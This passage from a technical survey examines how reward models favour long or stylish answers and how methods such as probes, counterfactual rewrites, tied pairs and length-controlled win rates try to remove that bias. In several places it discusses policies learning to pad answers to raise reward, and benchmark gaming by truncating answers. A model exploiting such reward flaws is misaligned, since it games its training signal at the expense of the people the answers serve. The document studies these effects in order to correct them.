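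The two approaches can change the correlation between score and length in opposite directions. Skywork-Llama-8B gives wordy math answers lower scores, even though its scores correlate positively with length on a broad benchmark. The probe raised that correlation from 0.267 to 0.305, as we would expect from removing an unfair penalty on long answers. A method that forced the correlation to zero would have increased the penalty. In the older DeBERTa model, which favors long answers, the probe cut the correlation from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy across the five reward models on the same benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

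The probe doesn't fully isolate padding, however. A verbose answer may explain its steps better, and that benefit becomes part of the direction too.

### When pooling prompts hides the bias

Fein and colleagues point out another weakness of corrections like Huang and colleagues' local regression. These corrections measure the bias across all prompts together, but a developer usually chooses between responses to a single prompt.

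Suppose one prompt has answers of 50 and 100 words, another has answers of 500 and 550 words, and the reward model gives 0 to the shorter answer and 1 to the longer in each pair. If we sort the four answers into those above and below 300 words, each bin contains one 0 and one 1, so the MMD penalty is zero even though the model prefers the longer answer in both pairs. Narrower bins would detect this. But a reward model can also reduce a pooled correlation by lowering the score of every response to prompts that call for long answers, which doesn't change which response it prefers for any prompt.

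Fein and colleagues tested this by selecting the best of 64 candidates for each prompt. Their probe reduced the average strength of the within-prompt correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04, and did better than the pooled calibration. Selecting among 64 candidates puts much less optimization pressure on the corrected score than training a policy against it would.

Removing a direction works less well when it also carries useful information. Fein and colleagues measured whether reward models preferred statements of high confidence when the answer was correct and low confidence when it was wrong. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which started at 0.350, full removal lowered it to 0.129, while half-strength removal left it almost unchanged. They also couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken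 users without giving up something else, such as agreement with users who were right.

### Independence among responses with the same content

Path-specific fairness offers a condition that doesn't require removing everything associated with a feature. Tian, He and colleagues, in *SPARC*, apply it to medical images. Some diseases are more common in one sex, so a diagnosis may legitimately depend on sex through the disease. Tian and colleagues permit the path from sex to disease to image to diagnosis, and forbid the path from sex to image to diagnosis. They prove that the forbidden effect is zero if

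$$\mathcal{I}(S; X \mid Y) = 0$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Once we know the true disease $Y$, the image $X$ must reveal nothing more about the patient's sex $S$. This also guarantees equalized odds, which a researcher can measure.

To approach this condition, Tian and colleagues train one network to alter the image slightly and another to predict the patient's sex from the altered image and the true disease. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the dependence between diagnosis and sex among patients with the same disease status fell from 0.0112 to 0.0012, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 85.87% to 85.80%.

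For a reward model, the useful points would replace the disease, and padding would replace sex. The score should then not vary with length among responses that make the same points. The two scores in the table that don't respond to filler, $2K$ and $2.5K$, satisfy this condition. The original and decorrelated scores fail it when the data include responses that make the same points at different lengths. The designer still has to decide how much a point is worth, but this condition doesn't force that value down just because making a point takes words.

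The conditional penalty in *Beyond Reward Hacking* effectively uses the raters' choices in place of a count of useful points. This is convenient, but a preference label may already contain the bias, whereas Tian and colleagues condition on the true disease. Suppose raters favor long answers and a reward model reproduces their choices perfectly, scoring every chosen response 1 and every rejected one 0. Its score doesn't vary with length among the chosen responses or among the rejected ones, so the model passes the test while keeping all of the raters' bias toward length.

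*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* constrains the forbidden effect itself. It looks for the predictor with the lowest error among those whose average forbidden effect is zero. It does this by adding a multiple of the effect to the error and choosing the multiple that brings the effect to zero. For the padding rule, with $A$ equal to 1 for the instruction to write in detail and 0 for the instruction to be brief, the constraint on the score $r$ would be

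$$\sum_{k,l} \mathbb{E}[r \mid k,l]\,\big[P(l \mid A{=}1,k) - P(l \mid A{=}0,k)\big]\,P(k \mid A{=}0) = 0$$

For each number of points, we subtract the average score of brief responses from the average score of detailed ones. We then average these differences, weighting each by how often brief responses make that many points. In the worked example, a detailed response with 3 points would have 5 sentences and an original score of 8.5. The brief response with 3 points scores 7.5, so the effect of padding is 1.

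No reward-model paper discussed here trains with this constraint. Doing so would require a count of the useful points in each response and a record of how the writer was trying to write, which preference datasets usually lack. Positivity would also have to hold. It fails in the worked example because every response with 3 points has 3 sentences and every response with 4 points has 6. Any score would therefore satisfy Tian and colleagues' condition there. Other merits would need measuring too. If the longer of two responses with equal points tends to be more accurate, a score that properly rewards accuracy will look biased toward length unless accuracy is also a permitted mediator.

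The loss would also need some adaptation. The paper gives exact solutions for predicting a single outcome with squared error or cross-entropy, whereas a reward model learns from differences between two scores. A designer could add the constraint to the Bradley-Terry loss as a penalty and minimize the sum numerically.

The constraint also applies only to an average. A reward model that added a point for padding on half of all prompts and subtracted a point on the other half could satisfy it, and a policy could still learn to pad its answers on the prompts where padding raised the score. To prevent this, a designer would have to impose the constraint separately on each kind of prompt and collect enough matched responses for each.

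## Can one feature of a response be changed while the rest stays fixed?

Researchers can ask a language model to write matched responses instead of looking for them in a dataset. If a response makes 4 points in 6 sentences, the model can try to make the same points in 4 sentences. Such rewrites can also supply combinations of features that the original data lacked, which helps with the positivity condition. But it is hard to get the model to change only what it was asked to change.

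### Rewriting twice to measure an effect

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, use rewrites to measure how strongly a trained reward model responds to an attribute such as length or sentiment. They define the effect as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $X$ is the prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of one response that differ only in whether they have the attribute. Nobody has both versions, so they tell GPT-4o to make a response longer, for example, and to change nothing else.

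GPT-4o doesn't fully comply. It usually corrects typos, whatever attribute it is supposed to change, so comparing the original with the rewrite mixes the effect of the attribute with the effect of the corrections. Reber and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite, returning the attribute to its original value, and compare the two rewrites. For a response $y$ to prompt $x$ that starts without the attribute, the estimate is

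$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(y, 1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 1), 0)\big)$$

where $\text{Re}(y, w)$ is a rewrite of $y$ with the attribute set to $w$. For a response that starts with the attribute, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it. RATE averages these differences over the dataset.

To test RATE, researchers added typos only to movie reviews that began with a vowel. They then estimated how much beginning with a vowel affects scores from the reward model FsfairX, which should be close to zero. One review full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite, which began with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6. A second rewrite, which began with a vowel again and still had no typos, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −2, while comparing the two rewrites, as RATE does, gives 0. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite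 estimate became more negative as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. Unintended changes must follow the same distribution whether the rewrite adds or removes the attribute, and they must affect the score separately from the attribute. The second assumption would fail if length raised a reward model's score only in clean prose. RATE compares two rewrites, both of them clean, so its estimate would include the effect of length even if the original responses had too many typos for length to raise their scores. They present the theorem only as proof that imperfect rewrites can work in some circumstances.

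The assumption about direction is doubtful when the attribute is length, because a model tends to add facts when asked for a longer answer and drop them when asked for a shorter one. In the earlier worked example, suppose the rewriter turns 3 points in 3 sentences into 4 points in 6 sentences, and then back again. RATE would give an effect of 3.5, which is the total effect of asking for detail, although only 1 of that 3.5 comes from padding.

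One of the published examples shows that rewriting an answer to change its length can also change its content. The original answer listed "Smaller form factors available" as an advantage of solid-state drives and scored 0.134. A longer rewrite scored 0.174. When that version was shortened, it scored 0.163 and said that these drives come in smaller sizes than hard drives, a comparison the original didn't make. The estimated effect of length is 0.040 with one rewrite and 0.010 with two, so most of the apparent benefit of length remained after GPT-4o shortened the answer.

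Even with these problems, RATE is much better than comparing average scores. For several leading reward models, that comparison gave a much larger effect of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, also compare rewrites with each other. They had two language models rewrite 120 conference submissions in opposite directions and five models review the results. Giving a paper's contributions more prominence raised its overall score by 0.19 on average, but giving them less prominence also raised it, by 0.05. The difference of 0.14 is a better estimate of the effect of prominence, since some of the 0.19 probably came from the rewriting itself.

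The measured effect of an attribute also depends on which model does the rewriting. Under the standard review instructions, versions of papers that emphasized the evidence scored 0.30 higher than versions that played it down when GPT-5.5 wrote both, and 0.63 higher when Claude Opus 4.8 did. The two models had the same rewriting instructions but evidently made different changes.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit to a text is a compound treatment, because it changes wording along with the intended attribute. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. They recommend comparing any targeted edit with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text. An audit of a reward model could include the same control with little extra work.

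### Pairs with the same content or the same length

Rewrites can also become training data. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, draw a graph in which content and length together determine the text, and the text determines the score. Content and length may also affect each other, and rewriting a response to change one while preserving the other is meant to remove the arrows between them.

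The study started with 699,000 comparisons and kept pairs in which the preferred response was longer. It then sorted responses into five length bins and discarded pairs whose responses were in the same bin or four bins apart. GPT-4o-mini produced about 945,000 new comparisons from 50,000 of the remaining pairs. In half, it changed the length and tried to keep the content, for example by adding or deleting filler and repetition. In the other half, it kept the length and changed the content, for example by removing details or substituting facts.

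Kim and colleagues then had a reference model score the original pairs and the comparisons in which only length was meant to change. They called a pair length-biased if the model's preference reversed in more than half of that pair's comparisons, and they flagged 47.43% of 49,861 pairs. They had selected pairs in which the preferred response was longer, so this figure doesn't describe ordinary preference data. Some close preferences would also have reversed after any rewrite, and a paraphrase control like the one Yang and colleagues recommend would show how many.

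The flagged pairs supply two kinds of training example, 412,286 in total. The first kind comes from pairs where the reference model prefers the longer response but switches to the other one once GPT-4o-mini cuts the longer response to the same length. The shortened response and the other response form a new pair, with the other response labeled better. The second kind pairs an original response with a degraded version of about the same length and labels the original better.

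These labels rest on the assumption that a preference between responses of similar length reflects their content. But the top bin runs from 377 to 5,220 tokens (words or pieces of words), so two responses can count as similar in length even when one is more than ten times as long as the other. Even if two responses were equal in length, a preference between them could come from tone or formatting.

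Kim and colleagues tested the original and retrained reward models on human comparisons in which the preferred response was at least two bins shorter. The original model scored the preferred response higher in 24.9% of them, and the retrained model did so in 49.3%. The average on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. Guessing would give about 50% on both tests, so the retrained model seems to no longer favor long answers, but it still doesn't reliably give better content a higher score.

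The results were more encouraging when the reward model was used to train a policy. Against a fixed competitor, the policy trained with the new reward model won 32.55% of the time, compared with 28.45% for the policy trained with the old one, and average response length fell from 2,048 to 1,118. Brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement, because a policy trained with an earlier length correction called ODIN wrote responses with an average length of 1,026 and won only 11.34% of the time.

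### Responses written for other prompts

A designer can avoid rewriting responses by reusing others from the dataset. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, divide the causes of a preference into a contextual signal, which depends on how well a response fits its prompt, and artifacts, such as length, bold text and stock phrases, which depend on the responses alone.

Liu and colleagues compare responses to each prompt with responses written for other prompts, and they label these new comparisons by rule. A response written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt, and two responses written for other prompts tie. A long answer with bold text therefore wins when only it is on topic, loses when only the other response is, and ties when neither is, so its style doesn't predict the label. Each original comparison yields 14 new ones. After discarding those that an ordinary reward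 model already handled well, they had 2.4 million training examples, up from about 700,000.

They claim that training on this data removes the arrow from artifacts to the label. Their proof relies on the labels of the new comparisons, but the original comparisons remain in the training set, and in about 60% of those the chosen response is longer. The new data weakens the overall association between length and winning but leaves it unchanged among responses that answer the prompt, which are the ones a reward model normally has to compare.

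Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Accuracy rose from 51.54% to 65.57% on difficult chat comparisons but fell from 94.58% to 90.62% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in math and coding. The new data may also have been too easy in one respect, since a model can tell an on-topic response from an off-topic one without checking any reasoning.

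Using the reward model to choose the best of 64 responses raised the length-adjusted win rate from 40.52% to 62.82% and shortened the average response from 2,992 to 1,770 characters. The unadjusted win rate also rose, from 57.62% to 63.03%, so the shorter responses did better even without a correction for length.

### Better and worse versions of the same answer

A reward model can't learn from off-topic responses to distinguish a correct answer from a relevant but incorrect one. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Crome, which adds rewritten answers that the model can learn this from. A language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them, and the better version is labeled the winner.

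To discourage the use of style, Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them ties. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The designer doesn't have to list the style features, which helps when nobody knows what a reward model will pick up.

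In the paper's causal graph, arrows run to the true reward from the question and the causal attributes, but not from the spurious attributes. Rewriting an answer to change its factuality cuts the arrows into factuality but not the arrows out of it, so the rewrite can also change attributes that factuality affects. The theoretical analysis therefore assumes that spurious attributes are not descendants of causal ones. It also assumes perfect rewrites and a true reward that depends on only a few causal attributes and their combinations. Under these conditions, the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes.

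The assumption about descendants fails when extra content makes an answer longer. Suppose an upgrade turns an answer with 3 points in 3 sentences into one with 4 points in 4 sentences. A reward model that only counted sentences would rank this and every similar pair correctly, so training on upgrades alone could strengthen a preference for length. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that causal and spurious attributes can affect each other, and they use tied pairs partly to address this problem. The 4-sentence answer beats the 3-sentence one under the original question, but the two must tie when paired with an unrelated question.

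If a reward model adds the same amount per sentence whatever the question, the ties push that amount to zero. But a model that adds 0.5 per sentence only when a response is on topic would satisfy every tie and keep its length bias for all the responses that matter. RRM has the same gap. Neither paper draws this conclusion. A trained model may well learn the simpler rule, but the ties don't guarantee it.

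A reward model built on Gemma-2-9B-IT that compares two responses directly reached 81.22% accuracy on RewardBench with ordinary training, 82.54% with RRM and 87.84% with Crome. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from safety, where it scored 87.14% to RRM's 74.70%, and reasoning, where it scored 94.39% to RRM's 87.27%. Crome may do better in these categories because its rewrites include answers that are on topic but wrong or unsafe.

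Crome also did better on reWordBench, which changes the wording or format of responses but is meant to preserve their meaning. But Crome's accuracy fell by 19.78% from RewardBench to reWordBench, and RRM's fell only slightly more, by 21.54%. Much of Crome's advantage on the altered responses therefore comes from its higher accuracy on the unaltered ones rather than from lower sensitivity to style.

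Srivastava and colleagues also tried a kind of tie that is closer to a path-specific rule. They rewrote the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the loser's style, then labeled the rewrite and the winner a tie. Training with these ties did best on reWordBench, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. They note that the content match is imperfect, which could make some tie labels wrong.

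### When no matching text exists

In the worked example, every point takes one sentence, so the detailed response can't keep its 4 points if it is cut to the brief one's 3 sentences. Kim and colleagues' method requires a similarly impossible text whenever a long response has to be matched in length to a much shorter one. They discard the most extreme pairs, so the method doesn't correct the comparisons in which length differs most.

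Language models asked to shorten a text heavily may leave things out. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports that texts passed from one model to another shrank from about 195 words to about 50, mainly because the models deleted information. The texts stayed on topic, so a rough measure of similarity could miss much of the loss. Models also have trouble hitting a requested length. *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (2025) found that Gemini couldn't keep exactly to the length it was given, especially when compressing heavily.

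A designer who wants to remove only the effect of padding has an easier rewriting task than one who wants to remove every effect of length. For padding, the rewrite must make the same four points in four sentences, and an editor can produce it by deleting the two sentences of filler.

### The rewriter's own style

*VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to calibrate language-model judges, distinguishes two errors in rewriting. The rewriter may accidentally change the content the judge is supposed to evaluate, or it may change a style feature other than the intended one. When a rewrite is meant to measure the effect along a forbidden path, the first error adds part of the effect along a permitted path, and the second adds the effect along another forbidden path.

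Errors in stylistic edits tend to be systematic. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared how people and language models revise essays. The models changed the meaning more than people did, and in a common direction. Even when asked for minimal edits or grammar corrections, they often changed an essay's conclusion.

A reward model can learn to recognize such a style. In Kim and colleagues' pairs of equal length, the original is always preferred to GPT-4o-mini's rewrite, so a model could do well on them by giving lower scores to anything that sounds like GPT-4o-mini. Crome is less exposed to this problem because its rewrites are preferred when they improve a response and rejected when they degrade it. RRM avoids the problem because it doesn't rewrite anything.

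Edits made without a language model can also change other features. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) used a program to introduce bugs into code, and the program also standardized the code's formatting. The correct versions kept their original formatting at first, so formatting helped identify the buggy ones. Passing both versions through the same tool would remove that clue. RATE takes a similar approach by comparing two texts that GPT-4o has rewritten.

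### Checking that the content survived

Errors in content are harder to fix because someone has to notice them. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check their rewrites, and it rejected at most about 1% of them. Either GPT-4o-mini almost always preserved what it was supposed to, or the classifier was lenient.

*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) gives some reason to suspect that such checks are too lenient. Kaliutau planted one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "roughly 1.5 percent" with "exactly 1.5 percent". Four language models judged whether each altered passage still meant the same as the original. They then judged a version in which one of the four, Gemma 4 31B, had also reworded the text around the planted change. Rewording raised the rate of false approval by 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points.

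In one case, a judge detected that "often" had become "always" but approved the passage because it classed the change as minor. An explicit checklist of things to compare, including certainty and frequency, reduced false approvals by 24.0 to 76.0 points. The checklist is easy to add, but one judge still approved 19 of the 80 altered passages when using it.

Kaliutau's examples also show why confidence is harder to rewrite than length. Changing "may" to "will" makes a sentence sound more confident, but also strengthens its claim. For some attributes, the requested version makes no sense. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of neutral questions, it produced phrases such as "annoyingly the same size".

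### Deleting instead of rewriting

Some researchers use fixed rules instead of free rewriting. *DynaCF* (2026) makes simple substitutions in responses and discards results that differ too much from the original. In math and code, the edited version must also keep key elements such as numbers. Training examples with no valid edited version keep their original weight, so any bias in them remains.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses rules that each remove one behavior and leave the remaining text unchanged. The researchers applied them to 46,500 model outputs. The rule for concluding summaries changed 23.5% of the outputs, and none of the 10,907 edits checked had removed an answer line. Of the sentences the disclaimer rule removed, 87% were actually disclaimers.

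Deletion suits the padding rule because it shortens a response without adding the rewriter's style. Deletion works only if the unwanted feature occupies its own stretch of text, which is often true of a closing summary but not of a confident tone. The rule also has to match the right text. When the researchers checked a rule meant to catch text addressed to the grader, all 20 passages it matched were legitimate content.

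## What value should a blocked feature be held at?

Deleting a response's disclaimers sets their number to zero, which is reasonable because many good responses have none. Zero makes no sense for length, since a response with no words has no content to score. A designer who blocks a path from length therefore has to choose another reference value, which is the length used to score each response in place of its actual length.

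### When the choice changes the ranking

Suppose a score is the sum of a content term and a style term, $r = c + s(l)$, where $l$ is the length in sentences. If we hold two responses at the same length $l^*$, both get $s(l^*)$, so their scores differ by $c_1 - c_2$. The ranking and the Bradley-Terry probability are therefore the same whatever value we choose for $l^*$.

The choice matters when style and content interact. For example, one response might give a difficult proof, where each extra sentence of explanation helps a lot, and another might give a simple rule that needs less explaining. Suppose their scores at length $l$ would be

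$$r_1(l) = 3 + l, \qquad r_2(l) = 5 + 0.5\,l$$

The proof's lead is $0.5l - 2$, which is zero when length is held at 4 sentences. At 2 sentences, the proof scores 5 and the other response 6, so the proof has a 27% chance of winning. At 6 sentences, the proof scores 9 and the other response 8, and its chance is 73%. Blocking the path from length stops the score from depending on each response's actual length, but which response is favored still depends on the length chosen for both.

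Choosing a "typical" length doesn't settle which response scores higher either, because the median and the mean can give different results. If responses to this prompt have 2, 3 or 10 sentences equally often, the rule scores half a point higher than the proof at the median length of 3, but half a point lower at the mean of 5.

### Six possible values

To compare the main options, suppose the proof has 9 sentences but needs only 5 to make its points, while the rule has 3 and needs all of them. The median length across all prompts is 3 sentences. The baseline policy, the language model before any training against the reward model, answers this prompt in 6. With nothing blocked, the proof scores 12 and the rule scores 6.5.

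| Length used | Question it answers | Proof | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | What would they score with none of the feature? | 3 | 5 |
| Median over all prompts (3) | What would they score at an ordinary length? | 6 | 6.5 |
| The rule's length (3) | Would the proof win at its rival's length? | 6 | 6.5 |
| The proof's length (9) | Would the rule win at its rival's length? | 12 | 9.5 |
| Baseline policy's length (6) | What would they score at the length the starting model uses here? | 9 | 8 |
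| Random draw from responses to the prompt (2, 3 or 10) | What would they score on average over the lengths people see here? | 8 | 7.5 |
| Length their points need (5 and 3) | What would they score without padding? | 8 | 6.5 |

Zero is a suitable value for bold text and exclamation marks, since a good response can do without them. Holding length at zero means extrapolating to a response that can't exist. The median length over all prompts is possible, but it may be absurd for a particular prompt, such as a yes-or-no question or a request for an essay.

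Using the other response's length makes the winner depend on which response we adjust. Always using the shorter length avoids this, but the rankings can then form a cycle. Suppose a third response has 9 sentences and scores 8 at any length. The rule beats the proof by 6.5 to 6 at 3 sentences, the proof beats the third response by 12 to 8 at 9 sentences, and the third response beats the rule by 8 to 6.5 at 3 sentences. No reward model that gives each response a single score can reproduce these results.

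The baseline policy avoids this problem because its length doesn't depend on which responses we are comparing. Using its length is close to measuring a natural direct effect. We can average the difference in score over all the lengths the baseline policy would produce for the same prompt, as in the formula for that effect in *Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity* (2026), instead of reducing them to one number. Drawing a length at random from the responses to a prompt works the same way, except that the responses can come from any writer. Both responses being compared should get the same drawn length, because otherwise one could win just because it drew 10 sentences.

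The last option in the table gives the two responses different lengths, so the style terms may not cancel even in an additive model. It holds padding constant rather than length, and it corresponds to the permitted-path score. A designer who forbids only padding should use it, although it requires knowing how many sentences the points need. (Designers of path-specific objectives for AI agents face a similar choice when they pick a default action.)

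A designer who forbids every effect of length has no obvious value at which to hold it. It would help to rank the same pairs of responses at several plausible lengths and count how many rankings change. If almost none do, the score is close to additive over that range and the choice of length hardly matters.

### Giving both responses the same length

AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chatbots, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

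$$\Pr(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{sd}}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of the model $m$ and the baseline $b$, and sd is the standard deviation of the difference in their lengths. The $\theta$ terms measure general quality, $\phi$ measures the effect of the length difference, and the last term allows a model to be better at some instructions than others. Dubois and colleagues get the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over the instructions.

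The shared length need not be specified, because the regression uses only the difference in length. A pair of 50-word answers and a pair of 500-word answers both have a difference of zero. This assumes that the shared length doesn't affect which answer wins. In the example of the proof and the rule, the log odds at equal lengths are $0.5l - 2$, and the regression has no term that could represent this dependence on $l$.

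The correction still makes the benchmark much harder to game by asking a model for longer answers. Dubois and colleagues found that the standard deviation of win rates across concise, standard and verbose prompts, relative to their level, fell from 25% to 10%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the difference had a p-value of 0.07.

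The improvement was uneven across models:

| Model | Concise to verbose, original | Concise to verbose, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gap grew slightly in percentage points but shrank relative to the model's higher win rate. Some of the remaining advantage may be deserved, since a more detailed answer can contain more of what the user needed.

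### When a model never writes at the reference length

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) raises the more serious concern that the regression can estimate how a model would do at the baseline's length only if the model sometimes writes answers of about that length. AlpacaEval doesn't check this requirement, which is called the positivity condition.

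D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found a possible failure of length correction when they trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One version learned to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and its answers became 1,883 characters longer on average. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 6.99 points, compared with 5.08 for a version trained on minimally revised answers. But on MixEval-Hard, which checks answers against known correct ones, the first version's best gain was 2.45 points, compared with 7.65 for the second. They suggest that the length correction may have been inaccurate for such a verbose model. We also can't rule out that the GPT-4 Turbo judge favored answers in its own style.

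The correction could fail if a model's answers are all longer than the baseline's by the same amount. Suppose they are always about one and a half standard deviations longer, so the hyperbolic tangent is about 0.9, and the model's log odds of winning are also 0.9. The regression fits equally well with a quality advantage of 0.9 and no length effect, which gives a length-controlled win rate of 71%, or with no quality advantage and a length effect of 1, which gives 50%. Adding instructions won't help if every answer still has the same excess length.

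Dubois and colleagues penalize large values of $\phi$, so their regression would tend to attribute wins to the model's quality rather than to length. They added the penalty to stop a different kind of cheating, in which a developer cuts a model's bad answers down to a few characters and leaves its best answers at full length, so that the regression attributes the losses to brevity. When they tried this with GPT-4's answers, the original win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it. The penalty makes sense against truncation, but for a model that is always verbose, it may attribute to quality wins that are due to length.

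D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose asking such a model for shorter or longer answers to supply the missing lengths. The answers must keep their content, or the estimated effect of length would include the effect of the lost content.

### Keeping the observed length

*CoLD*, the method for scoring steps in mathematical solutions, leaves each step at its actual length and subtracts the score it would get with correctness removed. Zheng and colleagues begin their causal derivation with a fixed reference length $\ell^*$, but it cancels out when they subtract the effect of length from the total effect.

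This difference can still reward padding when points and length interact. In the earlier example, four points were worth 9.6 in 4 sentences and 10.4 in 6. If we instead hold length at 3 sentences when we subtract, the four points are worth 9.2 in both cases.

The formula that *CoLD* uses in practice also contains an interaction. After collecting terms, it is

$$r^*(x) = \big(r_\theta(x) - c\big)\,\sigma\big(b_\phi(\tilde{x})\big) - \alpha\,\ell(x)$$

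Here $r_\theta$ is the original score, between 0 and 1, $\ell$ is the number of tokens, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The network $b_\phi$ estimates the bias from $\tilde{x}$, a noisy copy of the step. Zheng and colleagues present $c$ as the strength of the correction, but it can also reverse the direction in which padding changes the score. Suppose padding a good step raises $\sigma(b_\phi)$ from 0.5 to 0.6 while $r_\theta$ stays at 0.9. The first part of the formula then falls from −0.10 to −0.12 if $c = 1.1$, but rises from 0.10 to 0.12 if $c = 0.7$. Zheng and colleagues got the best accuracy with $c = 1.1$ on solutions by Llama 3 70B and with $c = 0.7$ on solutions by a smaller model.

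The deduction $\alpha\ell$ limits this problem. The setting that did best with Llama 3 70B deducted only 0.0001 per token, but it reduced the average length of the solutions the jointly trained model chose on the MATH500 problems from 494.9 to 313.2. Half of the candidates were lengthened versions of the other half, so many pairs probably had nearly equal scores and a tiny deduction could decide between them. Accuracy rose slightly, from 48.2% to 49.2%. Raising the deduction to 0.1 per token shortened the chosen solutions further but reduced accuracy to 38.8%.

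Nobody can observe a step that has lost all its content but kept its length. Zheng and colleagues approximate one by adding noise to the numerical codes of the tokens, which scrambles the words without changing how many there are. When they removed the noise, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 47.2%. They acknowledge that some meaning may survive the scrambling, in which case the method would subtract part of the credit for content.

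### Fixing neurons at their medians

Shinoda and colleagues choose reference values for neurons instead of for the text. They consider length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words that a response repeats from the prompt. For each feature, they pick the neurons whose activations have the strongest positive and negative rank correlations with it. They then record each neuron's median activation on 500 RewardBench examples and use that value for every new response.

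They also tried setting the neurons to zero and giving one response the other's activations. They report that medians did best on reward-model benchmarks but give no figures for the alternatives, so we can't tell by how much.

The results for FsfairX on RewardBench show little change in length bias:

| Version of FsfairX | Accuracy when the better response is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | Overall |
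|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.14% | 77.93% | 86.68% |
| Style neurons at medians | 95.25% | 78.02% | 86.80% |
| Fixed deduction for length | 93.45% | 85.12% | 89.67% |
| Huang and colleagues' regression | 93.45% | 85.95% | 90.08% |

If the chosen neurons carried most of the effect of length, accuracy should have risen noticeably when the better response was shorter. It rose by 0.09 points, compared with about 8 points for the regression. Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that their method avoids the losses other corrections cause when the better response is longer, but those losses were under 2 points here.

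Their concern has more support on RM-Bench, which varies the style of correct and incorrect responses. The regression raised FsfairX's accuracy from 49.82% to 80.07% when the worse response was more stylish, but lowered it from 88.43% to 59.64% when the better response was. It seems to have replaced a bias toward style with a bias against it. Holding the style neurons at their medians left the accuracies almost unchanged, at 49.04% and 88.95%, so the original bias remained.

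The method had a larger effect on GRM, a smaller reward model. When GRM labeled pairs for training, it preferred the longer response 54.85% of the time before the intervention and 51.71% after it. For exclamation marks, the figure fell from 67.61% to 61.90%. FsfairX's figure for length was 63.19% before and 63.35% after. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the two models differed because they fixed fewer neurons in FsfairX, about 1,900 out of 2.2 million, compared with 21,500 out of 1.2 million in GRM.

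FsfairX's labels nevertheless produced a slightly better policy with the intervention. A Llama 3 model trained on them had a length-controlled win rate of 39.49%, up from 37.78% without it, and an ordinary win rate of 51.19%, up from 49.74%. The intervention didn't reduce length bias in the labels, so that can't explain the improvement. It may have improved the labels in some other way, or the difference may be noise.

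### Are these the right neurons?

A neuron's activation can rise with length without affecting the score. Holding such a neuron at a fixed value does not change the score, which would fit the results for FsfairX. A neuron can also correlate with length because it tracks how many useful points a response makes, and holding that neuron fixed would block a permitted path.

Even if a neuron carries information about length to the score, others may carry it too. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies backup components in GPT-2 small, which take over when researchers disable the ones that normally do a task. Ranking components by the effect of disabling each one alone worked poorly for finding these backups. A reward model might similarly recover a response's length from neurons that Shinoda and colleagues left alone, especially since most of the neurons they chose are in early layers.

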